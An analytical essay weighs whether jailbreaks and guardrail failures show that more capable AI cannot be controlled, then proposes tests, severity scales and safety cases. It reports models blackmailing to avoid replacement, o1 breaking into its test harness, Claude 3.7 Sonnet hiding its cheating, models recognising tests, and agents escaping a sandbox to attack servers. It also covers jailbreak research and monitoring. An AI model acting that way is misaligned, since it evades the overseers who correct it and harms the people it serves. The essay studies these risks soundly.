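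Others have drawn the same conclusion from later failures. MIRI describes today's problems, including jailbreaks and Grok's antisemitic posts, as "clear early indicators that this technology is very difficult to control". In testimony on openparliament.ca, Andrea Miotti granted that Grok's sexualised images need a different short-term remedy but said "the underlying problem is the same". Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can't ignore* (2026) asks how likely developers are to control an AI smarter than humans if Elon Musk can't reliably stop Grok from undressing people.

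Their case combines three arguments, about how hard the two tasks are, how developers make models, and how companies behave. It helps to consider them separately because some evidence that strengthens one weakens another.

### Failing at the easier task

The question about Musk and Grok compares two tasks:

1. Stopping a chatbot from giving answers that everyone recognises as harmful is easier than controlling a system far more capable than people.
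2. Developers have tried to stop those answers and failed.
3. Someone who fails at an easier task will probably fail at a harder one.
4. Therefore, developers will probably fail to control far more capable systems.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give a reason to doubt that blocking harmful answers is the easier task. Their main example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. Such an email may just mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file, as ordinary work emails do. The harm is in the file, which the model is never given, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

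Narayanan and Kapoor find the same difficulty with bioweapons and propaganda. Most of the questions that a bioweapon-maker would ask are about synthetic biology in general. A propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories and then add the misleading context himself. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had about 50 times as much effect as false ones, so even a model that never wrote a falsehood would be useful to a propagandist.

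Controlling a powerful system could be easier in this respect. A security firm that can't prevent every burglary in a city may still guard one vault well. Similarly, a developer that can't judge the purpose of every email might still stop an agent from taking a few dangerous actions, if it can specify them in advance.

Safety engineers in other industries would also object to judging the model alone. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that engineers traditionally assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Research on the most advanced AI models usually examines the model apart from any particular use, whether the danger is that it gives bomb instructions or that it escapes human control. But the damage a model can do also depends on what it has access to.

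Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents and to systems that exploit faults in their own training. They also make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user's purpose. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, accepts that many safeguards belong outside the model but argues that some belong inside it.

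They had first listed sexual images made without consent as another exception, but corrected themselves because a model can't determine whether the person consented. A developer can still refuse to make any nude images. They consider that a worthwhile sacrifice, whereas refusing to write any emails would be absurd. By their own analysis, then, stopping Grok from undressing people in images was one of the easier tasks, so the Chicago Policy Review chose its example fairly well.

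The Grok example is weak because of its second premise. Failing at an easy task without really trying doesn't show that a harder one is impossible. The Chicago Policy Review argues that AI companies have strong motives to prevent such incidents, because the incidents lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. But X left the image tools open to paying subscribers for days while regulators on several continents complained.

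The argument therefore needs a case in which the task was easy and the developer tried hard, which is hard to find. Sexualised images were fairly easy to block, but X made little effort. Developers have worked hard to stop chatbots from helping people make biological weapons, but that task is difficult because the dangerous knowledge overlaps with medicine and skilled attackers keep looking for gaps. Chatbots encouraging suicide may come closest, since hardly anyone has a legitimate need for such answers and OpenAI has worked on the problem for over a year, but the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed its testing, so its effort is in dispute.

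Alexander has a reply that doesn't depend on which task is easier. He cites an experiment in which Redwood Research tried to train a story-writing model never to describe violence. Redwood had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate. Alexander suspects that another 6,000 might halve it again, but that the rate might never reach zero.

If that pattern held, 60,000 examples would cut the failure rate about a thousandfold. That would be a very good result for offensive jokes, but not good enough for a system with a million chances to do something irreversible. Alexander expected OpenAI to reach the ordinary standard of computer security, at which only spy agencies and a few obsessives can break in. AISI's seven-hour jailbreak suggests he was about right for the best-protected subjects. He thinks this approach fails once "even one failure would be disastrous".

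He adds that a smart enough system could pretend to be good while people were watching and misbehave later, and training can't correct a fault that the system hides.

These are serious reasons for concern, but they depend on whether a powerful system could do irreversible harm in one step and whether it would hide its intentions. A clever prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to hot-wire a car is little evidence of either.

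### Models that developers train but do not design

MIRI and Miotti rely more on a shared cause:

1. Developers produce a model's behaviour by training, and they don't understand the result well enough to predict what it will do in new situations.
2. This is why they can't reliably prevent simple harms and have to patch each fault after it appears.
3. They will produce far more capable systems in the same way.
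4. A fault in such a system could do irreversible damage before anyone patched it.
5. Therefore, developers won't be able to control far more capable systems reliably.

This argument doesn't depend on which task is easier. If a footbridge and a motorway bridge contain steel from the same bad batch, a crack in the footbridge is a reason to inspect the motorway bridge, even if footbridges are harder to build.

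Few people deny that developers understand their models poorly. The Chicago Policy Review quotes OpenAI researchers who admitted in 2024 that they can't reason about AI safety as engineers do about cars. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) says that designers can probably find out fairly quickly why an aeroplane tends to tilt left in unusually low air pressure, but he thinks a satisfying explanation of why a language model wrote "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades of work.

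A commenter on his post expected researchers to have good tools for such questions in less than ten years. Either way, developers have to decide now whether to release models they can't explain.

Developers do sometimes find the cause of a fault, although MIRI holds that they patch such problems with little insight into what caused them. In April 2026 OpenAI had to stop ChatGPT from constantly mentioning goblins and gremlins. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports that the company traced the habit to a personality setting called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language and a delight in the world's strangeness. This was an easy case because millions of users could see the goblins. A fault that appears rarely, or only when nobody is checking, would leave developers with much less evidence.

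Some models can already tell when they are being tested, which makes faults harder to find. According to the Chicago Policy Review, an outside organisation that evaluated Claude Opus 4.6 doubted that its tests could reveal much about the model's alignment, because the model was so good at recognising them. This threatens any attempt to control systems by patching their faults, because developers can only patch the faults they find.

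The differences between developers are evidence against the argument. The same random search found 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and none of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Every leading company trains its models, so if training were the whole explanation, their guardrails would fail about equally often. Most of the gap must come from something the companies do differently, and lack of effort is the most likely explanation.

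MIRI could answer that even the best-protected models fail, since AISI eventually broke every system it tested, however much its developer had invested. Training may therefore explain why every company's models fail sometimes, with neglect explaining why some companies' models fail much more often. This seems right, but the most notorious failures happened at companies that had taken less care, so they do little to support the argument from a shared cause.

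Its third premise, that future systems will come from the same process, is also open to doubt. Byrnes expects the most powerful systems to differ greatly from today's language models, working more like brains and learning as they solve problems. He uses this against optimists who treat the good behaviour of language models as evidence about all future AI, but it applies equally to pessimists who treat jailbreaks as such evidence. MIRI could reply that developers would train a brain-like system too, and would understand it no better. That reply would support the general worry about training, but it would not show that any particular jailbreak is relevant to future systems.

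### Is a jailbreak a loss of control?

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dismiss the evidence from jailbreaks because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot gets it to do what they want, so the chatbot is under the user's control rather than the developer's.

Sam Marks objected in a comment under Byrnes's post that the developer had failed, because it wanted a model that would never produce racist text, whatever the input, and a user got some with little effort. Marks suspects that part of the cause is a tendency left over from the first stage of training, in which the model learns to continue any text plausibly.

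A jailbreak is good evidence that a developer's training didn't fix the model's behaviour, but very weak evidence that the model has aims of its own. A bank guard who lets in anyone wearing a uniform has been badly trained, but that doesn't mean he is planning to rob the bank. The model helped the thief with his password stealer because he asked it to.

A system that is easy to manipulate would still be more dangerous if it had more power. A powerful system that obeyed whoever manipulated it could cause a catastrophe even without a goal of its own. But that would be catastrophic misuse, and some protections against misuse, such as vetting users and monitoring accounts, would do nothing to stop a system that was pursuing its own goal.

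MIRI's memo also contains more relevant evidence, from tests in which nobody jailbroke the model:

- In artificial office scenarios, models from all the developers tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.
- OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise in which one of the target computers failed to start. The model found a way into the program that was running the whole test and had the secret text copied straight to itself.
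- A user caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks. It apologised, then went back to cheating in places that were harder to spot.

In each of these cases, the model itself chose a method that its developer didn't want, which jailbreaks can't show. The agents that attacked real companies in 2026 are stronger evidence of the same kind, since the damage wasn't simulated. The earlier cases have innocent-sounding explanations. Researchers had deliberately closed off the honest options in the office scenarios, and o1 obtained the text that its instructions told it to obtain. Most of all these cases look like overzealous pursuit of an assigned task and don't show a wish to escape, but a capable enough system might do great harm through overzealousness alone.

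### The case that AI is easy to control

Besides dismissing jailbreaks, Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Their reasons are worth considering because they concern whether AI can be controlled, rather than how chatbots behave in conversation.

Their main reason is that developers can read and change every number inside a model, which no parent or employer can do with a human brain. If a model were secretly planning murder, they argue, training would tend to dismantle the circuits that did the planning and reuse them for more useful tasks. Researchers can also run an experiment, erase the model's memory of it and repeat it under slightly different conditions, as often as they like. Each generation of controllable AI can also help people control the next.

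Anthropic's experiments on Mythos 5 after its break-in show how useful this can be, because the company could restart the model from the middle of the break-in, which is impossible with a human suspect. But the experiments also showed that Anthropic had misjudged the model, and the company's good tools for investigation had not given it control beforehand.

Access to a model's numbers has the same limitation. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* agrees that access is a reason for hope but warns of a "huge gap" between having the numbers and understanding them, and research is closing that gap slowly. Training also strengthens whatever behaviour it rewards. OpenAI unintentionally rewarded a model for seizing control of the computer it was working on, and that kind of behaviour became more common. Training can remove a dangerous tendency only if it rewards what developers actually want.

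One commenter on Byrnes's post accepted that each generation of AI can supervise the next if every generation makes sure that its successor shares the right aims. But this doesn't clearly work if people merely prevent each generation from causing a catastrophe while they use its labour. In that case the systems might behave well until they reached tasks too hard for a human to check, and then act together against their supervisors. Nobody has yet shown that developers can make sure that even one generation has the right aims.

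Marks suspects that much of this dispute comes from people picturing different systems. He is very optimistic about language models that aren't much smarter than the smartest humans, but he worries about systems that are far smarter and work where people can't easily watch them. Two people could therefore agree about everything chatbots have done so far and still disagree about whether more powerful systems can be controlled.

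### Companies that release known faults

The third argument is about companies' behaviour:

1. Developers have released products with faults that they knew about or could easily have found.
2. They did so under pressure from competition and money, and that pressure will remain when systems are more dangerous.
3. Avoiding a catastrophe will require every developer of a dangerous system to take enough care despite that pressure.
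4. Therefore, at least one developer will probably fail to control such a system.

The conclusion is that developers *won't* control such systems, which is a weaker claim than that they *can't*. Byrnes, who stresses this distinction, would still expect a catastrophe even if someone found an easy technical solution, because people might not use it. Some would build an AI with its own ambitions because they wanted to make money or win a war. Others would do so because they consider an obedient AI unethical, or just out of curiosity.

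Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, agrees that the companies are reckless. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* calls OpenAI's conduct negligent and compares the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face with putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will get through without crashing. But Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", because he thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and many key discoveries are still missing.

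If Newport is right about that, the companies' carelessness will do limited damage. But he gives little evidence about how fast AI is improving. A reader replied that models had scored under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles, early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. The reader somewhat overstated the result, because the best score depended on the software around the model, but progress was still very fast. It is therefore risky to assume that superintelligence is far away, though puzzle scores don't prove that it is close.

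A better objection is that companies take more care when more is at stake. Their guardrails are already far stronger for biology than for most other subjects, and OpenAI gave up a planned release because GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its scope. So carelessness about offensive posts may be a poor guide to how a company would handle something that could kill its own staff and customers.

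The history of other industries is less comforting. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* attributes the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, to flight control system flaws that managers knew about and played down. Lives were obviously at stake, and Boeing had long experience with safety. Boeing remained one of the giants of its industry, as did Volkswagen after it cheated on emissions tests for years, so the market doesn't reliably remove companies that cut corners.

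A company also has to recognise the danger in time to take care. In June 2026, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents passing messages without permission, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run.

Every company that can build a dangerous system also has to handle it responsibly, because a good record at Anthropic or OpenAI would offer little protection against a careless competitor. Suppose five companies can build such a system and each has a 90% chance of handling it responsibly. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

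If the danger is neglect, people already know several remedies. Miotti wants existing law to make companies liable for present harms. The Chicago Policy Review also favours liability, along with mandatory outside testing of leading models for catastrophic risks. Such measures could make every company as careful as the best one, but they would not help if even the best company didn't know how to control its systems.

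The more of Grok's failures we blame on carelessness, the weaker they are as evidence about the limits of training, just as a fire started by a candle is little evidence of faulty wiring. *If Anyone Builds It* argues both that no team could safely build a superintelligence with modern methods and that today's companies would bungle it anyway. Both claims may be true, but the same failure can't count fully as evidence for each.

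### Present harms first

Some people accept much of this but still think catastrophe is the wrong thing to work on now. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, because resources are limited and systems able to threaten humanity seem remote. It compares concern about such systems to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

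This position allows that present failures and future dangers are connected. Brookings calls it extremely risky to develop superintelligent systems before researchers make progress on misalignment, and suggests that work on today's misalignment could provide clues to the later problem. Alexander reached a similar view from the opposite direction. He wanted people who object to racist chatbots and people who fear killer robots to work together, since neither group can get what it wants until companies can control their systems.

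How far people working on present harms and people working on loss of control can cooperate depends on which argument is right. If simple and catastrophic failures come from the same gap in understanding, research on why models misbehave should help with both. If the failures come from neglect, both groups need laws that make carelessness expensive. But a filter that recognises sexual images would do almost nothing to control a system that broke out of its test environment, so a government could greatly reduce present harms while making hardly any progress on loss of control.

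Brookings's reason for waiting is also weaker now. Brookings cited signs that progress had slowed and called the agents of the time "glitchy". About a year later, OpenAI's agents had administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's servers.

### Too unreliable to be dangerous?

The word "glitchy" suggests the opposite inference, that if developers can't even make a chatbot refuse a simple request, the technology may be too crude to threaten anyone.

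This confuses reliability at refusing with reliability in general. A system may be unreliable at refusing and excellent at everything else. AISI found that jailbroken models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards, so their failure to refuse did not indicate poor understanding. It also found only a weak link between models' capability and their resistance to attack, which makes poor resistance weak evidence of how capable a model is.

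A system can be dangerous without being reliable at dangerous tasks. An agent that succeeds in 1% of its break-in attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts. A failed attempt does little to set back a software agent unless someone notices it and shuts the agent down.

Unreliability offers some protection against long plans. If a plan has 100 steps and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the whole plan works only about 0.6% of the time. If the agent can notice its mistakes and retry each failed step once, the chance of success rises to about 78%. These numbers assume that the steps are independent and that mistakes do no lasting damage, but outside a computer they often do. An agent can rerun a program, but it may not be able to repeat a laboratory procedure after using up the only sample.

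So clumsiness probably makes today's systems less dangerous at long physical projects than at hacking. It also makes an early attempt at something terrible more likely to fail in public, as Alexander hopes. This protection depends on the agents' mistakes, which developers are trying hard to eliminate.

### The doomed rock climber

In the arguments so far, success at preventing small harms is good news. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne suggest that it could make things worse. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so if someone gave it to her, she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

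They apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen eventually.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.
5. Therefore, people shouldn't add safety measures to AI.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

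Optimists deny that failure is certain and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that safety requires increasing precision, while causing damage requires none. Even if AI helped to improve safety, they argue, the balance between protection and danger would still fluctuate, and one bad period might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

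Another reply is that we can limit the damage when failures happen. Cappelen and colleagues welcome ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI might spread. But they doubt that such measures could contain the final catastrophe, because the measures rely on the same fallible people and undoing harm is harder than preventing it.

People can also hope to learn from a failure, as a climber who breaks her ankle might prepare better next time. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every later one, and that developers may not apply the lessons as fast as AI advances.

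Their argument doesn't apply directly to most chatbot guardrails. By "failure" they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and a filter for sexual images doesn't postpone such an event. The argument could apply indirectly, because they note that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money and developers will build dangerous systems sooner.

The argument is weakest in assuming that an early failure would prevent a later one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure now would kill 10,000 people and a failure in ten years would kill a million. If the early failure did prevent the later one, a safety measure that only postponed failure would lead to 990,000 more deaths, and one that might prevent it for good would need a better than 99% chance of doing so to be worthwhile. But if developers carried on after the early failure and the later one happened anyway, refusing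 the safety measure would have added 10,000 deaths and saved nobody.

The argument therefore works only if a small disaster makes people stop or change course. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty and accept that it complicates the calculation. The agent incidents of 2026, which killed no one, slowed the companies only briefly. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in September and released new ones in November. A disaster with thousands of deaths would surely provoke a stronger reaction, but it would be reckless to let one happen in the hope that people would learn enough from it.

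### How much the failures should change someone's mind

Someone who is unsure can use Bayes' rule to work out how new evidence should change a probability. Suppose she starts with a 50% probability that developers can't control far more capable systems with anything like today's methods. All the numbers here are invented.

She first considers the plain fact that chatbots keep producing forbidden outputs, for whatever reason. If the hypothesis is true, she would almost certainly expect to see such failures, so she gives them a probability of 0.95. But she would expect them even if it is false, because some companies are careless and some requests look innocent. She gives them a probability of 0.8 in that case. Her new estimate is

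(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54.

All those failures have moved her only from 50% to 54%, because she expected nearly as many of them either way.

Now suppose that she ignores the careless companies and asks whether developers fail even when they make a serious, well-funded effort. She gives such failures a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. Starting again from 50%, she gets

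(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75.

Failures despite serious effort therefore move her estimate much further, to 75%. She shouldn't apply both updates, because the failures of all kinds already include those that happened despite serious effort.

Counting headlines would mislead her for a similar reason. Many reports of chatbot failures describe the same weaknesses in the same few models, so a tenth report adds very little evidence to the first. If she treated ten such reports as independent evidence of the weaker kind, she would mistakenly reach about 85%.

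The 75% result depends heavily on the 0.3, and the people in this dispute would disagree about that number. Someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor might say that even the best effort will fail to block some kinds of misuse, whether or not stronger systems are controllable. Raising the number to 0.7 for that reason would lower the result to 56%. Someone who agreed with MIRI that both failures share a cause might lower it to 0.1 and end at 90%.

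The result also depends on the starting probability. With the original 0.9 and 0.3, someone who began at 1% would end at about 3%, and someone who began at 90% would end at about 96%. These two people could agree completely about the evidence from guardrails and still end up slightly further apart than before.

She also has to decide what counts as a failure before she looks at the results. If one jailbreak after seven hours of expert work is enough, then even the best guardrails have failed. But she should have expected that whether or not stronger systems are controllable, so 0.3 is far too low a probability of failure if they are. If she counts only guardrails that ordinary attackers can break with little effort, some of the serious efforts have succeeded. With the original numbers, a success would lower her estimate from 50% to about 13%.

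## What evidence would settle the question

A result can change someone's mind only if it could have come out the other way. The claim "our guardrails work" is too vague to test like this, because whatever the result, a company can cite millions of refusals and a critic can cite one jailbreak.

### A claim that a test could refute

To make a testable claim, a company has to state the harm, the failure rate it will tolerate, the users it has in mind and the attacker, if there is one. For example, a company might claim that when a teenager who isn't trying to get past the safeguards mentions suicide, its chatbot gives practical help with a method in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations. Another might claim that an expert team with a month and $50,000 has less than a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. Either claim could be true while the other was false, and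 they need different tests.

The tolerated failure rate should depend on the damage each failure does, as the expected-loss bound implies. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard already names the harms and the attacks, but the claim must also include a limit on how often harmless requests are blocked.

Amer and colleagues point out that blocked information may include a warning or a remedy, so refusing more is not automatically safer. They want anyone who offers an assurance to say which parts are proved, which are measured and which are only expected. They also ask who has the authority to suspend the system if the assurance turns out to be wrong.

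### What a clean record proves

If testers run *n* independent conversations and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because a system with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of producing no failures, which drops below 5% once *p* is above about 3/*n*. So 300 conversations without a failure support "under 1%", and it takes 3 million to support "under one in a million". One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

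Supporting the claim about teenagers would take 300,000 conversations without a failure. Testers could run that many if a program played the teenager, but the conversations would have to resemble real ones, including the very long ones in which OpenAI admits its safeguards can weaken. Rewording each of 300 stories a thousand times would be closer to 300 trials than to 300,000, because a chatbot that handles one wording well will usually handle the others.

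The automated judge is a bigger problem. FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers. At that rate, 300,000 conversations without a single failure would still produce about 6,900 false alarms that people would have to check. The same judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If a judge missed failures that often, a clean record would support only the claim that the failure rate is under 1.3 in 100,000.

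### Attackers do not choose prompts at random

The rule of three assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the tested ones, but an attacker deliberately looks for prompts unlike those. Suppose that one prompt in a billion gets past a guardrail. Three million random trials would then find no failures 99.7% of the time, and a failure rate of "under one in a million" would be correct for ordinary users. But an attacker who found a prompt that worked could use it every day.

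MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that none did as well under attack as in ordinary use.

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), announced that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". The rule of three applies to the 1,000 random attacks behind that claim, but not to the 500 that an expert chose, because those are not a random sample.

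Attackers also differ widely in skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, describes a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. But 74% of the participants never broke one, and the remaining 1,179 averaged about 133 breaks each, so the overall rate isn't typical of either group.

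To test whether guardrails can stop experts, it makes more sense to count attackers than prompts. If 60 expert teams each spent a month and $50,000 looking for a universal jailbreak and all of them failed, the rule of three would put the success rate of such teams below 5%. The test would cost $3 million, which a leading developer can easily afford. The teams would have to work separately, and the result would no longer hold once someone invented a better method.

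### Rating the jailbreaks that people find

Testers will keep finding some jailbreaks, and they need to agree with developers on how much each one matters, which they often don't at present. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, complains that developers listen to its reports but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a common scale. It covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks and has four factors, according to Kumari, in *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes how the scores run from 0 to 3:

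| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what other tools already offer | About as much as the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can use it, and the attack then runs automatically |
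| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because it sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A jailbreak that gave the thief his password stealer could work every time and still get a low rating if he could buy an equally good program or get one from a less protected model.

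Scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond other available tools is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but a poor way to measure whether guardrails are improving, because those other tools improve too. When open-weight models catch up with a closed model, the capability-gain score for a jailbreak of the closed model can fall to zero, even though its guardrail is no stronger and the public is probably in more danger. Also scoring each jailbreak against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2026, would help track progress.

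Anthropic had published a similar draft when Claude Fable 5 returned after the dispute over its jailbreak. The Forum invited comments on its own draft until 21 December and advised people not to rely on it before then.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that the method comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why their most advanced systems are safe enough to build or release. This shifts the burden of proof to developers, who must justify a system's safety even if critics have not found a failure.

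On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

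A safety case for such a run might claim that no agent will damage an outside computer. It could rest on three supporting claims, for which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the sort of evidence that OpenAI has in mind:

- Training does not reward agents for breaking their limits. People and AI agents check the training tasks for faults that a model could exploit.
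- Agents cannot leave the sandbox. Red teams use partly trained versions of the model to look for a way out.
- If an agent does get out, a live monitor pauses the run before it does harm and alerts someone on call. The agent's records go into storage that it can't alter.

All three claims would have been false before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had rewarded a model for taking control of its computer, the agents found a way onto the internet, and staff let an earlier run continue after an alert. Writing the claims down might have led someone to check them. But the people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so the safety case needs a reader who is trying to refute it.

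Evidence from tests that the model can recognise would be hard to assess, even for a hostile reader. OpenAI suggests that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required one safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It also recommends training frontier models without live internet access.

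Most of the people who check OpenAI's decisions belong to OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review those decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers, found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

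Governments could provide outside reviewers. Semafor's *View* reports that the White House asks US developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but doesn't plan to publish how it will assess their cybersecurity risks. The columnist thinks there isn't much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. But secrecy makes the assessment less useful for settling a public dispute. A convincing check would need reviewers whom the developer can't dismiss, with access to the full records and the power to stop a run.

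### What 153 beginners did in a laboratory

Any safety case about misuse has to estimate uplift, which GAO could not do because it had no comparison with search engines. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either leading chatbots and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

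For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the chatbot users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people in the internet group (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to conclude that the chatbots were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

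The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks, which they had not planned to do. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a one-quarter reduction in a beginner's chances to more than a doubling, but they hardly fit a tenfold increase.

Chatbot users also tended to get further before they failed. The chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Among chatbot users, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others. But the chatbots frequently gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

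Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Chatbots have improved since mid-2025, and more experienced people might get more out of them. The trial also didn't require participants to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project.

The study also can't show whether guardrails help, because it used models with the safety classifiers turned off. Testing that would require a third group using the same chatbots with every safeguard on. If that group did no better than the internet group while people with unprotected chatbots did much better, the guardrails would be preventing real uplift. If all three groups did equally well, jailbreaking those chatbots would give a beginner little practical help in the laboratory.

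### Do models that refuse well also stay within scope?

An uplift trial tests only the danger of misuse. If simple guardrail failures are also evidence of loss-of-control risk, models that readily comply with harmful requests should also tend to exceed their instructions when they act as agents.

Gray Swan already publishes some relevant data. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In separate tests of agents on ordinary tasks, the same three models cheated in 0.8%, 1.1% and 8.0% of runs. The models rank in the same order on both measures, as we would expect if the argument is right, but the rankings would match by chance one time in six, and two of the three models are closely related.

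Other comparisons give less consistent results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for not cheating, while two Google models were the best at resisting prompt injection. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also notes that a model's performance depends heavily on the type of test. Cheating also differs somewhat from leaving an authorised scope, since an agent can cheat without touching anything forbidden.

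A proper study would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and more if many came from the same few companies. Testers would send each model plain harmful requests as well as jailbreaks. They would pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one, as Scale AI's *Fortress* does, so that no model could do well by refusing everything.

The same models would then run as agents on a simulated network, with a clear list of the machines they may use. Some of the jobs would be impossible within those limits, so an honest agent would have to report failure. The testers would also count how many of the possible jobs each agent finished, because an agent that did nothing would never break the limits. They should run every job twice, once with the product's safeguards on and once with them off, and check how often a model recognises that it is being tested.

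Even a strong correlation could mean either that one technical weakness causes both kinds of failure or that careful companies are better at preventing both. If the correlation disappeared among models from the same company, the second explanation would be more likely.

An experiment could separate the explanations more clearly. Researchers could give copies of one open-weight model different amounts of refusal training, change nothing else, and test which copies stay within the scope of their tasks when acting as agents. If copies with more refusal training stayed within scope more often, the two behaviours would share a cause that training can affect. If the amount of training made no difference, a jailbreak would be poor evidence about how an agent behaves. The experiment would cost little compared with training a new model, and researchers would not need any developer's cooperation.

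### Does safety effort keep its value?

Even a perfect correlation among today's models wouldn't show what happens as capability grows. Developers' past improvements don't show it either, because capability, effort and attack methods all changed at once.

Researchers could separate them by training models of four sizes in the same way, then making three versions of each with different amounts of safety effort, say one, two and four units of computing and staff time. Attackers with equal budgets, who don't know which version they face, would look for universal jailbreaks. The researchers would record how long each search took and how often each version acted outside its assigned scope when working as an agent.

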